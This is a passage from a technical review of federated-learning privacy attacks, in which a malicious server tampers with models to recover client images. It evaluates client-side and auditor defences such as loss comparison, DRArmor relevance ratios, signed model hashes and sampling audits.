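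### Geminio and the losses it raises

*Geminio* (Shan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) offers more direct evidence on local steps. It lets the attacker describe the images it wants in ordinary language, for example "any weapon?". A vision-language model scores how well each image in a public set matches the description. The server then trains the weights so that matching images have a high loss and all others a low one. Images with a high loss tend to have large gradients, so matching images dominate the update, and the server recovers them with an existing search method. With batches of 256 images, the attack isolated 65% of the matching images.

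Shan and colleagues also ran the attack under FedAvg. A client trained once on all of its 256 images in batches of eight, which takes 32 steps, and the server still recovered a clear picture of a safe. The server had assigned the client a small learning rate (the size of each step), so training hardly changed the malicious weights. They give 0.000001 as an example. This result contradicts the claim that local training makes all such attacks ineffective, but the client can easily check the learning rate. If the project agreed on 0.01, the client has no reason to accept a rate 10,000 times smaller.

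A limit on the size of the weights wouldn't catch Geminio. Its largest weight was 1.64, compared with 0.35 in a clean model and 2,773 in the fishing attack. Losses on individual images are much more revealing. Shan and colleagues found that matching images had clearly higher losses than the rest of the batch. They call loss inspection promising but warn that a server can train an adapted version that keeps these losses down.

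### Five trial steps before training

Wang and Li proposed a test based on how the model changes when the client starts to train it. Before its regular training, the client takes five gradient steps on 128 randomly chosen local examples. After each step, it records the mean, standard deviation and largest absolute value of the parameters in the first and last linear layers, the first convolutional layer and, in a transformer, the first and last attention layers. For up to three batch normalisation layers, it records the outputs instead, specifically to check for SEER.

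The client then compares each new value $x$ with the values from the earlier steps. If these have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the Z-score is

$$Z = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Suppose a layer's average weight is 0.100, 0.102, 0.098 and 0.100 after the first four steps, and 0.110 after the fifth. The standard deviation of the first four values is 0.0014, so the fifth value's Z-score $Z$ is about 7. If any Z-score exceeds a chosen limit, the client discards the trial and does not take part in the round. The five steps took between 0.72 and 0.88 seconds on a desktop computer with a fast graphics card.

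The test is attractively fast, but there is little evidence that it works. Wang and Li describe it as a defence against all known attacks of this kind, but publish detection results only for the fishing attack on a ResNet-18. They don't report results for an imprint module or for SEER. The paper's appendix explains which layers each attack changes but adds no measurements.

In the one result, some Z-scores under attack also fall within the range seen in honest training. In an honestly trained ResNet-18, the highest Z-scores rose as training progressed and later fluctuated, with peaks just below 4,000. Under the fishing attack, the biases of the linear layer scored about 97.5 billion, far above any sensible limit. But the standard deviation of that layer's weights scored only about 2,160, and that of the first convolutional layer's weights 32.5, both below the honest peaks. The table lists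 the first and last linear layers separately with the same high scores, but a ResNet-18 has only one linear layer, so these aren't two independent signs of tampering.

Such extreme numbers probably come from dividing by a very small standard deviation. If the first four averages in the example had differed by only about 0.000001, the same fifth value would have scored 10,000. A modest change to a layer can therefore score high if the earlier steps hardly changed that layer. The attack's values came from the first trial step, when an honest model's scores are close to zero, so setting a limit for each step might distinguish an attack from an honest model better than using one limit for all five. Wang and Li do not report a numerical limit or a true or false positive rate.

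The choice of baseline also makes an inserted module hard to detect, because the client compares the model only with itself a few steps earlier. A module that changes smoothly during those steps would score low, however strange its weights were when they arrived. A client could use the trial steps as an additional warning, but it shouldn't treat a low score as evidence that the model is safe.

### Comparing the new model with the previous one

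Carletti and colleagues use an outside baseline, the client's own copy of the model from the last round in which it took part. They noticed that accuracy on a client's local data collapsed when the client received a SEER or Geminio model in round 150 of an otherwise honest training run. The server had trained those models to leak data, so they classified images badly.

The client could instead measure how far the weights have moved since the last round. In *Poison to Detect*, El Mestari, Zuziak and Lenzini (2025) explain that such distances are unreliable if the server uses an adaptive optimiser such as Adam, which adjusts each step according to earlier gradients, so honest changes vary a lot in size and direction. They propose planting marked examples in the training data and checking whether the next global model still reflects them. This suits the problem they study, a server that makes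 certain clients' models overfit, but it comes too late to prevent data theft, because the client has to send an update before it can check.

Carletti and colleagues compare behaviour instead of weights. In their loss test, Algorithm 2, the client computes the loss of every local example under both models and looks for four signs:

- The highest loss is large and has grown sharply.
- Many examples have a loss above the old mean plus three old standard deviations.
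- The 95th percentile, which 5% of the losses exceed, has grown sharply.
- The losses vary more relative to their mean.

Two signs are enough to flag the model. The gradient test, Algorithm 3, compares the gradient norms of individual examples to detect SEER, whose weights produce unusually small gradients. Its three signs are a large fall in the average norm, a large fall in the norms' standard deviation, and an average below a tenth of the old one. The client again needs two signs. Under the standard thresholds, an average below a tenth of the old one also counts as a large fall, because it has dropped by more than half, so this drop alone is enough to flag the model.

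| The client counts a sign if | Conservative | Standard | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The highest loss is above | 25 | 10 | 4 |
| and has grown by a factor of more than | 20 | 10 | 1 |
| The share of examples with unusually high losses is above | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| The 95th percentile has grown by a factor of more than | 3 | 3 | 0.8 |
| The relative variation has grown by a factor of more than | 2 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
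| The average gradient norm has fallen by more than | 80% | 50% | 0.001% |
| The standard deviation of the norms has fallen by more than | 40% | 20% | 0.001% |

The aggressive setting is too strict for normal use. Gradients usually shrink as a model improves, and this setting flags any model whose gradients decrease even slightly in both average and spread.

In an invented example of the loss test, a client has 100 images. Under its previous model, the losses have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.4, the 95th percentile is 1.3 and the highest loss is 2.5. A new model raises the loss to 30 for three images that match the attacker's description and lowers it to 0.02 for the rest. Two of the test's four signs are now present. The highest loss is above 10 and has grown twelvefold, and the standard deviation divided by the mean has risen from 0.8 to about 5.6. The other two signs are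 absent because only 3% of the images have high losses and the 95th percentile has fallen. The standard setting flags the model, but the conservative setting doesn't because it requires the highest loss to grow more than twentyfold.

Garov and colleagues argued that monitoring the loss was unlikely to reveal an attack like SEER, because one client's loss is noisy even in honest training and the server needs only one round to attack. Comparing individual examples under two models partly answers this objection, since the client no longer has to wait for a trend, but the noise still causes false positives.

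### Detection rates and false alarms

Carletti and colleagues simulated one group of 10 clients over 200 rounds and another of 100 clients over 100 rounds. They used five image datasets and gave each client a different mix of classes. The server behaved honestly except at four points in training, when it sent a tampered model to selected victims. The researchers tested four attacks that leave the model's architecture unchanged: Scale-MIA, paired weights, SEER and Geminio. They ran each of the 22 combinations of attack, dataset and group size ten times, with the weight check from Algorithm 1 and both comparison tests switched on.

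The detector flagged every tampered model in all 22 combinations, a true positive rate of 100%. The false positive rates were less uniform:

| Attack and dataset | False positives, 10 clients | False positives, 100 clients |
|---|---|---|
| Scale-MIA, CIFAR-10 | 33.9% | 0.1% |
| Scale-MIA, Fashion-MNIST | 24.3% | 0.1% |
| Scale-MIA, Tiny ImageNet | 0% | 0% |
| Paired weights, Fashion-MNIST | 0% | 0% |
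| Paired weights, MNIST | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| SEER, CIFAR-10 | 7.3% | 0.9% |
| SEER, CIFAR-100 | 0% | 0.1% |
| SEER, Tiny ImageNet | 0% | 0.1% |
| Geminio, all three datasets | 0% | 0% |

Ten runs with four attack rounds each give 40 attack rounds per combination. Catching all 40 is a strong result, but the true miss rate in any one combination could still be as high as about 7%. The paper reports only the three algorithms' joint result, so it is unclear how many attacks the loss or gradient test would have caught alone. This matters most for Scale-MIA and paired weights, because Algorithm 1 can recognise their patterns without any data.

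False alarms come from honest rounds, so the type of attack shouldn't affect them directly. Yet the false alarm rate was 33.9% in the Scale-MIA experiment and 7.3% in the SEER experiment, although both used the same network, dataset and number of clients. Carletti and colleagues used the training scheme from each attack's original paper, which may explain the difference. Results also varied between runs, and for Scale-MIA on Fashion-MNIST the standard deviation was almost as large as the average.

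Carletti and colleagues attribute these false alarms mainly to the loss test. One likely cause is that the client's previous model has just been trained on the client's own data and so fits it very well. When the server averages that model with those of other clients, the new global model fits this client's data less well, and losses rise without any tampering. If most of the old losses are close to zero, even a harmless rise can make them several times larger.

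With the conservative thresholds, the two highest false-alarm rates fell to 4.1% and 3.7%, which is still about eight false alarms in 200 rounds. Detection stayed near 100%, but these results are for Scale-MIA, which the weight check can detect without the loss test. The invented Geminio example above shows how the conservative loss test could miss an attack that the standard one catches.

A separate experiment gave all clients a similar mix of classes and tested only SEER and Geminio, with three runs per combination. The detector again caught every attack. For Geminio on Tiny ImageNet with 10 clients, the false positive rate rose from 0% to 22.8%, although one might expect fewer false alarms when clients have similar data. A project should therefore set its thresholds by running the tests on honest rounds of its own training, rather than rely on a published rate.

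The tests also take longer than the weight check. On a data-centre graphics processor, the loss test took 1.4 seconds for a ResNet-18 and 3.1 seconds for a ResNet-34, while the gradient test took 10.5 and 18.9 seconds. The client has to run all its local data through both models, and the gradient test also needs a separate gradient for each example. These times are acceptable for a hospital server, but the tests could be a burden on a phone, where running only the loss test may be more realistic.

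### Clients with an old model or none

Shan and colleagues conclude that comparing models over time is infeasible, because a malicious server can pick clients that have rarely or never taken part. An honest model will also have changed a lot if the client last saw it many rounds ago.

Carletti and colleagues tested this with 30% of clients taking part in each round, using SEER and Geminio on Tiny ImageNet. They measured the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen tampered model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one (the area under the curve), which is 0.5 for guessing. It was about 0.99 with 10 clients and 0.999 with 100, so moderate gaps between rounds did little harm to detection. But Tiny ImageNet had produced almost no false alarms when every client took part, and they report no 30% participation result for CIFAR-10, where false alarms were most common. At 30%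 participation, a client waits only about three rounds on average between selections, while phones in a large population may wait far longer.

Carletti and colleagues suggest that a client without a previous model compare the received model with a randomly initialised or public pre-trained one. They used a random model in the partial participation experiment whenever an attack hit a client in its first round, but don't report those cases separately.

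An untrained model makes sense as a baseline at the start of training, when the honest model is also untrained, but it is questionable for a client that joins halfway. An untrained classifier with ten classes has a loss of about 2.3 on nearly every image. An honest, well-trained model has very low losses on most images and high ones on a few, so its losses vary much more relative to their mean, and its gradients are usually much smaller. The client would take these differences for signs of tampering. A client that joins late would do better to ask another participant for a recent model that it has reason to trust.

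Keeping only the latest model creates a similar problem. If a tampered model passes the tests once, the client trains it and then uses it as the baseline for the next round. A server could also shift the weights a little in each round, so that no single comparison shows a large change. Carletti and colleagues didn't test gradual changes. A client can make such changes harder to hide by also comparing the new model with a few older ones it has kept.

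### Modules added later and modules present from the start

Carletti and colleagues didn't test inserted modules, so their 100% result doesn't directly measure how well these tests detect one. Whether a comparison would work depends on what the module does to the picture and when it arrives.

The 128-bin module sits in front of the hospitals' ResNet-18. Its second linear layer gives all units identical connections, so the ResNet receives the same pattern for every image, and only the pattern's strength varies with brightness. If the server adds this module halfway through training, the ResNet can no longer recognise anything. Most losses should then rise sharply compared with the previous model, and the loss test would probably flag the module.

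The server can avoid this by letting the image bypass the module and adding only the sum of the module's outputs to the next layer. If the server keeps that contribution small, the predictions and losses hardly change. The gradients for the module's weights also become small, but the server can still recover the images by dividing one small gradient by another. The gradient test is unlikely to help either, because it reacts only when the gradients of the whole model shrink, and those of the original layers would stay about the same.

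If a module was there from the start but receives its binning weights only later, the client's previous model contains the module without the binning pattern. The comparison then works as it does for a module added partway through training. It succeeds if the change damages the predictions and probably fails if the image can bypass the module.

If the binning weights are present in the first round, the client has no clean model to compare with. A random baseline helps little, because an untrained network has a loss of about 2.3 on ten classes with or without the module. A baseline built from the server's architecture also contains the module. In later rounds, the old and new models both contain it, so they behave alike. Carletti and colleagues acknowledge that first-round detection of hand-built attacks relies on examining the architecture or the weights instead of the model's behaviour.

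A client could eventually detect a module that blocks the image, because the network would never learn and its accuracy would stay near chance. If the module lets the image through, the network would train normally and the client would see losses fall from round to round as expected.

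## Finding layers that contribute little to the prediction

A module that lets the picture bypass it can go undetected by the loss test because it contributes almost nothing to the prediction. In *Nosy Layers, Noisy Fixes*, Nandi, Batista and colleagues (2025) treat this as a warning sign. Their system, DRArmor, looks for layers that respond strongly to the input but add little to the output. In a network that recognises cats, for example, a layer that only copies the picture into its gradients contributes little to the answer "cat".

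DRArmor works without an agreed architecture or an earlier model. It appears to be the only system with published detection rates for inserted layers, and on large networks those rates are too low to call the layers "easily detectable".

### Measuring what a unit contributes

DRArmor borrows its measure of contribution from explainable AI, a field that studies why a model gave a particular answer. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, wanted to show which pixels led a classifier to its decision. Their method starts with the network's score for a class and works backwards. Each unit divides its relevance among the units that fed into it, in proportion to what each supplied:

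$$R_i = \sum_k \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}\, R_k$$

Here $a_i$ is the output of unit $i$, $w_{ik}$ is the weight that connects it to unit $k$ in the next layer, and $R_k$ is the relevance of unit $k$. If a unit with a relevance of 10 received 6 from one unit and 4 from another, it passes 6 back to the first and 4 to the second. In practice, a small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.

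The total relevance is the same in every layer and equals the network's score. Bach and colleagues made this conservation rule part of the method's definition. Many formulas satisfy it, so two correct programs can assign different relevances to the same unit.

Deep Taylor decomposition leads to similar rules by way of calculus. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, start from a root point $\tilde{x}$, an input close to the real one for which the score is zero. For a photograph of a building, this might be the same photograph with the building blurred out. The relevance of pixel $i$ is the slope of the score at the root point, multiplied by the difference between the two pictures:

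$$R_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigg|_{\tilde{x}} (x_i - \tilde{x}_i)$$

A suitable root point is hard to find for a whole network, so Montavon and colleagues apply the formula to one unit at a time, from the output back to the input. They tested this on pictures of two handwritten digits, using a network trained to detect one digit and ignore the other. Most of the relevance fell on the digit it was trained to detect.

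Both methods compare pixels or units within a network that nobody has tampered with. Nandi and colleagues instead use them to compare whole layers.

### The ratio of gradient to relevance

For each layer $l$, DRArmor divides the layer's sensitivity to the input by its relevance:

$$D^{(l)} = \frac{\lVert \nabla_x f^{(l)} \rVert}{\lVert R^{(l)} \rVert}$$

The numerator is the norm of the gradient of the layer's output with respect to the input. The denominator is the norm of the relevances of the layer's units. The client flags the layer if $D$ exceeds a threshold, which is 0.5 in the published plots.

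Suppose a picture has two pixels with the values (2, 1). The server has put an inserted layer beside an honest one, and both feed the output layer:

- The inserted layer has one unit, which computes $3x_1 + 4x_2 = 10$.
- The honest layer has two units, which compute $x_1 + x_2 = 3$ and $x_1 - x_2 = 1$.
- The output layer multiplies these three values by 0.01, 3 and 0.9 and adds them up, which gives 0.1 + 9 + 0.9 = 10.

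The score is 10, of which the inserted unit supplied only 0.1.

| Layer | Gradient norm | Relevances | Relevance norm | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted | 5.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 50 |
| Honest | 2.0 | 9 and 0.9 | 9.05 | 0.22 |
| Output | 4.5 | 10 | 10 | 0.45 |

A threshold of 0.5 flags only the inserted layer. If the server shrinks the module's contribution to disturb the predictions less, $D$ rises further. The ratio is therefore a promising complement to the loss test.

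For large networks, Nandi and colleagues replace relevance propagation with deep Taylor decomposition and add a second measure, the Wasserstein distance between the relevances of neighbouring layers. This is the average distance by which the values in one layer would have to move to match those in the next. Turning the values 1 and 3 into 2 and 6 requires moves of 1 and 3, so the distance is 2. The client flags a layer if either the distance or $D$ exceeds its threshold. Adding the distance can therefore reduce the number of layers missed using $D$ alone, but not the number wrongly flagged.

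In the two-pixel example, the distance does not identify the inserted layer. It is 4.85 between the inserted layer and the honest one, and 5.05 between the honest layer and the output. Since the total relevance stays the same across layers, a layer with fewer units has more relevance per unit, so the distance can be large wherever the width of the network changes.

### When the whole prediction passes through the module

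The inserted layer in the example has low relevance because most of the score reaches the output by another route. But Nandi and colleagues set out to detect the LOKI module, whose three layers Zhao and colleagues put at the front of the model. These layers feed their output to the rest of the model, so the entire prediction passes through them. By the conservation rule, each of the three has the same total relevance as any honest layer that the whole prediction passes through. Nandi and colleagues expect malicious layers to have relevance close to zero, but the standard method can't produce that result for a module in this position.

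The norm in the denominator can still be small, because it depends on how many units share the relevance. A relevance of 10 divided equally among 100 units has a norm of 1, but among 10,000 units it has a norm of 0.1. Wide layers therefore tend to have a high $D$ whatever their function. In the hospitals' ResNet-18, the legitimate first layer applies 64 filters to a 32-by-32-pixel image, so it has 65,536 outputs.

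DRArmor also changes the propagation formula by multiplying the relevance by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 at each step back, which breaks the conservation rule. If $\gamma$ were 0.8 at every step, only about 1% of the relevance would remain after 20 layers, and the layers nearest the input would look the least relevant even in an honest model. Nandi and colleagues write that $\gamma$ is higher for layers with high gradients and high relevance. They give no formula for it, and it is unclear how a client could use a layer's relevance to choose $\gamma$ when it needs $\gamma$ to compute that relevance.

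The numerator is also a problem because a layer that copies data doesn't have to be unusually sensitive to its input. In the 128-bin module that measures average brightness, each weight is only 1/3,072, and the gradient norm of the whole layer is at most 0.2. An ordinary PyTorch layer of the same size with random starting weights has a gradient norm of up to 6.5. By this measure, the malicious layer is about 32 times less sensitive.

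With deep Taylor decomposition, the numerator may not matter. Nandi and colleagues define a layer's relevance as its gradient multiplied by the difference between the input and the root point. Multiplying the gradient by ten therefore also multiplies the relevance by ten, so $D$ stays the same. Taken literally, the formula then measures only the distance and direction of the root point from the input.

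The method works better for modules beside the main path, but the client then has to decide how to divide relevance where the two paths meet. Shortcuts in honest residual networks require the same decision. *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet* (2024) considers dividing relevance equally or in proportion to what each path contributed. Equal division would give the inserted layer in the example a relevance of 5 instead of 0.1, and its $D$ would fall from 50 to 1. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) warns that adding relevances of different magnitude from the two paths also produces artefacts. Nandi and colleagues tested mostly networks with residual blocks, but they don't explain how they divided the relevance.

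### The experiment with 200 clients

Nandi and colleagues simulated 200 clients and added three layers modelled on LOKI to each model, either at the start of the network or at random positions deeper in it. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and a collection of cat and dog photographs. In each round, every client trained the model it received and then ran the relevance analysis once.

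Relevance propagation separated malicious from honest layers on four of the datasets but struggled on ImageNet, so Nandi and colleagues used deep Taylor decomposition there. The rates below are for single layers, not whole models:

| Dataset | Honest layers | True positives, start | False positives, start | True positives, deeper | False positives, deeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 8 | 98.0% | 1.1% | 90.6% | 5.9% |
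| CIFAR-10 | 23 | 91.3% | 7.6% | 89.4% | 9.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 23 | 92.6% | 9.0% | 88.9% | 7.3% |
| Cats and dogs | 14 | 84.2% | 14.1% | 80.0% | 18.6% |
| ImageNet | 23 | 74.6% | 19.8% | 74.6% | 31.6% |

Detection is usually harder when the module is deeper in the network, and it is hardest in the ImageNet model. Nandi and colleagues say this is because relevance becomes diluted as it passes through more layers and because later layers are more specialised.

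The table must contain an error for ImageNet with the module deeper in the network. It gives a true positive rate of 0.746 and a false negative rate of 0.311, which sum to 1.057 but should sum to 1, because every malicious layer is either flagged or missed. The false negative rate agrees with the paper's reported average of 0.93 missed layers out of three, so the correct true positive rate is probably 0.689. The 0.746 may have been copied from the row for the start of the network.

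The abstract's overall rates, 0.910 for true positives and 0.890 for true negatives, are also hard to trace. The unweighted averages over the five datasets are 0.88 and 0.90 when the module is at the start of the network. When it is deeper, they are 0.84 and 0.86, after correcting the ImageNet figure.

### What a client would see

A model contains far more honest layers than malicious ones, so even a moderate false positive rate produces many wrong flags. On ImageNet with the module at the start, DRArmor flags on average 2.2 of the three malicious layers and 4.6 of the 23 honest ones. Only a third of its flags are right. The table gives the average number of flags per model, with the corrected rate for ImageNet:

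| Dataset | Right and wrong flags, start | Share right | Right and wrong flags, deeper | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.9 and 0.1 | 97% | 2.7 and 0.5 | 85% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.7 and 1.7 | 61% | 2.7 and 2.1 | 56% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.8 and 2.1 | 57% | 2.7 and 1.7 | 61% |
| Cats and dogs | 2.5 and 2.0 | 56% | 2.4 and 2.6 | 48% |
| ImageNet | 2.2 and 4.6 | 33% | 2.1 and 7.3 | 22% |

DRArmor misses an average of 0.76 of the three malicious layers per model, and Nandi and colleagues call the error rates "reassuringly small" because that is fewer than one. A client can't tell from this average how often the defence would stop the leak, because the three layers aren't equally dangerous. In LOKI, the pictures leak through the weights of the first linear layer, while the convolutional layer only passes them on. DRArmor could flag the other two layers nearly every time and still miss the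 leaking one in 76% of models. The paper doesn't give separate rates for the three layers.

A client that refuses any suspicious model needs only one correct flag. If errors are independent, DRArmor flags at least one of the module's three layers in 98% of the tampered ImageNet models with the module at the start. But with an average false positive rate of 19.8% per layer, it would also flag at least one of the 23 layers in 99% of untampered ImageNet models, again assuming independent errors. The figure is 84% for CIFAR-10 and 8% for MNIST. Errors in one network are probably related, which would lower these figures, but the share of untampered ImageNet models flagged can't fall below the 19.8% rate for an average layer.

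These are estimates because the published rates come only from models that contained three malicious layers. Nandi and colleagues do not report how often DRArmor flags a layer in an untampered model, which is what a client would receive in most rounds.

The MNIST network has three convolutional and two linear layers, so the count of eight honest layers seems to include two dropout layers (which randomly switch off units during training) and the final function that turns scores into log-probabilities. These last three have no weights, so they can't leak data through a weight gradient. If DRArmor passes them easily, its reported false positive rate is lower than its rate for the layers with weights.

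### Thresholds and honest layers with low relevance

DRArmor has two thresholds, one for the ratio and one for the Wasserstein distance, but the paper gives a single value of 0.5. Nandi and colleagues don't say how they chose it or whether they tested it on models they hadn't used to choose it. Because $D$ depends on the width of a layer and the scale of its weights, a threshold that works for one network may fail for another. A project team would have to set its own thresholds using models it knows to be clean.

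It is also unclear which quantity made the malicious layers detectable. The plots show gradient values, and Nandi and colleagues write at one point that malicious layers had higher relevance scores than honest ones, although the method is supposed to flag low relevance. The large gradients alone may have been enough. They also describe the layers at the start as disrupting the model's output, but they placed the deeper ones so that accuracy stayed the same. A layer that disrupts the output is relevant to it, so the two experiments may have tested different things.

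Some honest layers also contribute little. For example, low-rank adapters that start with one matrix at zero have no output, and therefore no relevance, in the first round. The first matrix still responds to the input, so its $D$ is infinite. An untrained network causes a more general problem, because none of its layers has learned to contribute to a correct answer. Nandi and colleagues trained for 15 to 200 rounds and don't report the first round separately.

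### A server that knows the test

Nandi and colleagues argue that DRArmor still works when the attack changes because it examines what layers do rather than how they look. They support this by moving the module to other positions and by comparing attacks in every round with attacks in randomly chosen rounds. For the comparison, they report the trained model's accuracy rather than detection rates. The server does not try to lower its $D$ in either experiment.

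The server could easily do so. In the two-pixel example, it can divide the inserted layer's weights by 1,000 and multiply the layer's connection to the output by 1,000. The unit now computes 0.01 instead of 10, but it still contributes 0.1 to the score, so the predictions and the relevance don't change. Its gradient norm falls from 5 to 0.005, and $D$ falls from 50 to 0.05, below both honest layers. The server can still recover the picture by division. This also works with a ReLU if the server divides the bias by 1,000 too.

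A client could instead measure the gradients of the layer's weights, which Nandi and colleagues also describe as a sign of tampering. The server would then rescale in the opposite direction, giving the inserted layer larger weights and a weaker connection to the output. To resist both kinds of rescaling, a detector would need a measure that doesn't change when the server shifts scale from one layer to the next.

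### When the test is worth running

For a client that can compare the model with a manifest, DRArmor would add computing time and false alarms without improving detection of inserted layers. Nandi and colleagues estimate that deep Taylor decomposition lengthens each training iteration by 15–25%. Relevance propagation takes longer in deep networks, with iterations of about 1.3 seconds on ImageNet. The researchers ran the simulation on a server with a data-centre graphics processor, so the delay on a phone could be quite different.

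DRArmor has no agreed architecture to compare the model with, so it has to identify inserted layers from their behaviour alone. This is much harder than comparing architectures, and explains why DRArmor misses a quarter of the inserted layers on ImageNet, although Carletti and colleagues call them easy to detect.

DRArmor is more useful when a hospital receives both the code and the weights from the server and has no manifest, or when the module has been in the model since the first round. A reviewer can then use its flags to decide which layers to examine first. In the ImageNet model with the module at the start, 12% of all layers are malicious, compared with 33% of flagged layers. But the weight checks are quicker, so the client should run them first. DRArmor would add the most if the server had disguised the weights and placed the module beside the main path. Nandi and colleagues didn't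 test that case, and the rescaling trick would probably defeat the current version there too.

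## Checks between clients and by an outside auditor

A client that examines only its own model can't tell whether the server sent other clients a different version, as it does in the LOKI attack. Clients can detect this by comparing the models they received. An outside auditor can also collect and compare models from several clients, or check the code that the server runs.

### Comparing model hashes

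Clients can compare models by exchanging a hash of everything they received instead of the whole model. A hash of the manifest isn't enough, because the manifest leaves out weight values. In LOKI's original form, all clients receive the same layers with the same shapes, and only the values in the filters differ. A hash that includes the weights is therefore different for every client, so any two clients who compare hashes will discover that something is wrong.

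The server can avoid this by sending everyone the same filters, and the main drawback for it is a larger module. This version also has no all-zero filters, which a client might have noticed. However, when Zhao and colleagues tested it under FedAvg, they multiplied the filters by 100 times the number of clients. With 100 clients, the single non-zero entry in each filter would be 10,000, which a weight check should easily find.

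A server could also give the same filters to every client in a group. If 100 clients form ten groups of ten, two randomly chosen clients still have different models 91% of the time. Comparing hashes therefore works well against LOKI unless the server sends every client the same version. It doesn't work against Fowl and colleagues' imprint module, because the server can send the same malicious model to all the clients and their hashes will match.

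### Attacks that need two versions

Some attacks on secure aggregation require the server to send different versions of the model to different clients. One is the attack described earlier, in which the server forces a gradient of zero on every client except its target. Pasquini and colleagues point out that the other clients can notice this, since honest training almost never produces a gradient of zero for every parameter. They could then refuse to take part in the aggregation. Secure aggregation can't finish with only the target left, so the server would learn nothing.

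Pasquini and colleagues also designed an attack that this precaution misses. The server trains the target's model so that two parameters in a normalisation layer have a non-zero gradient only if a particular picture is in the batch. In everyone else's model, the server sets those two parameters to zero, which also makes their gradients zero. The summed gradient for these parameters then comes from the target alone and reveals whether the target has the picture. The attack was about 99% accurate for batches of up to 128 images and over 96% accurate in the least favourable configuration.

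The other clients see nothing unusual, because ordinary updates also contain many zeros. Their models can differ from the target's in as few as two out of millions of parameters, so tests of losses or gradients are unlikely to detect the difference. Comparing hashes of the models would still reveal it. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), a survey, also recommends that clients verify that they all received the same model.

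Clients usually can't compare hashes directly, because all their messages pass through the server, which could replace each hash with the one the recipient expects. Pasquini and colleagues therefore have each client sign its hash. The other clients check the signatures, and each client stops if any of the hashes differs from its own. Clients should also sign the round number, because otherwise the server could send its target an old model with everyone's old signatures for it.

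This exchange adds a round of communication, which is a burden when phones often disconnect. Clients can sometimes combine the exchange with the messages that set up secure aggregation, but they don't repeat that setup in every training round.

### Tying secure aggregation to the model

Pasquini and colleagues' second remedy needs no extra messages. It changes the way clients calculate their masks, so that the masks cancel only if everyone received the same model:

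1. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret, as in ordinary secure aggregation.
2. Each client receives a model from the server and computes its update.
3. For each partner, the client puts the shared secret and the received model into a pseudorandom function. The output looks random, but the same inputs always give the same output.
4. One client in each pair adds this output to its update and the other subtracts it.
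5. The server adds up the masked updates it receives.

If client $i$ has the update $v_i$, received the model $\Theta_i$ and shares the secret $s_{i,j}$ with client $j$, it sends

$$y_i = v_i + \sum_{j>i} F(s_{i,j}, \Theta_i) - \sum_{j<i} F(s_{j,i}, \Theta_i)$$

In the earlier example, two clients hold the numbers 5 and 9 and share a mask of 40. If both receive the same model, the masks cancel and the sum is 14. If the server gives the second client a different model, for which the function returns 73, that client sends 9 − 73 = −64 and the sum is −19. The server can't correct this because it doesn't know the secret needed to calculate either mask.

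This prevents the leak because the server receives a useless sum, but no client learns that another client had a different model. The signed exchange is better for detection, and a project that can handle the extra messages could use both.

Tying the masks to the model also makes the sum useless if even one client trains on an outdated model by mistake. If each of 100 clients has a 1% chance of doing so, this will happen in 63% of rounds. In asynchronous training, where clients start and finish at different times, updates normally come from different versions of the model. Pasquini and colleagues consider the problem unsolved for such systems. Zhao and colleagues add that some methods for training on phones deliberately send different architectures to different devices.

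Both remedies also require clients to know one another's public keys in advance, for example through a trusted certification authority. Otherwise, the server can invent clients. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) describes an operator who includes one real person in a sum and simulates everyone else with zeros. The invented clients can report whatever hash the real one expects, and the server knows all the masks the real client shares with them. Comparing models is therefore useful only if some of the other participants are real and honest.

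El Mestari and colleagues propose tests for clients who can't communicate with each other. In one, a client adds a small secret pattern to its update and measures how much of it comes back in the next model. If the server averages ten clients' updates equally, about a tenth should come back. If much more does, the server has probably given this client a model built mainly from that client's own updates. The test doesn't detect a server that sends an imprint module but still averages all the updates honestly, because the pattern then comes back at its normal strength.

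### How many models an auditor has to inspect

An auditor could collect the models that some clients received and compare them with the manifest. The chance of catching a targeted attack depends on how many models the auditor inspects. Suppose the server targets 2 of 100 clients in one round and the auditor inspects 10 models chosen at random. The first target is outside the sample with a probability of 90/100. If so, the second is outside it with a probability of 89/99. The chance of seeing at least one tampered model is

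$$1-\frac{90}{100}\times\frac{89}{99} \approx 0.19$$

The auditor therefore misses both targets about four times in five. If the server repeats the attack and the auditor draws a new sample each time, the chance of catching it rises quickly:

| Models inspected per round | One attack round | Five attack rounds | Ten attack rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 65% | 88% |
| 20 | 36% | 89% | 99% |
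| 30 | 51% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 50 | 75% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

To have a 90% chance of inspecting a targeted model in a single round, the auditor would have to inspect 69 of the 100 models. Sampling works even less well for phones. If 10,000 phones take part and the server targets two, inspecting the models sent to ten phones gives only a 0.2% chance of including a targeted one.

These figures assume that the auditor recognises every tampered model it sees. An exact comparison with the manifest detects nearly every model with inserted layers. With a test that catches three out of four tampered models, the 19% falls to 14%.

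Secure aggregation makes it harder to target only a few clients with an inserted module. Masks cancel only if all updates have the same length, so a server that gave two clients a longer model couldn't unmask the entries for the extra layers. It would have to put the module into everyone's model and send the binning weights only to its targets. Inspecting any one client's model would then reveal the extra layers, but an inspector would find the malicious weights only by happening to pick a target. The zero-gradient attack is even easier to find, because 99 of the 100 clients receive a tampered model.

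The server must not know in advance which clients the auditor will inspect, or it will send those clients models without malicious modules. The auditor should therefore choose the clients after the server has sent out the models, so clients have to keep copies. A ResNet-18 takes up 44.7 MB, so copies from 200 rounds need about 9 GB. That is little for a hospital but too much for most phones. A phone could keep only hashes of the models, which take up a few kilobytes. Comparing hashes shows whether two clients received different models, but not how the models differed.

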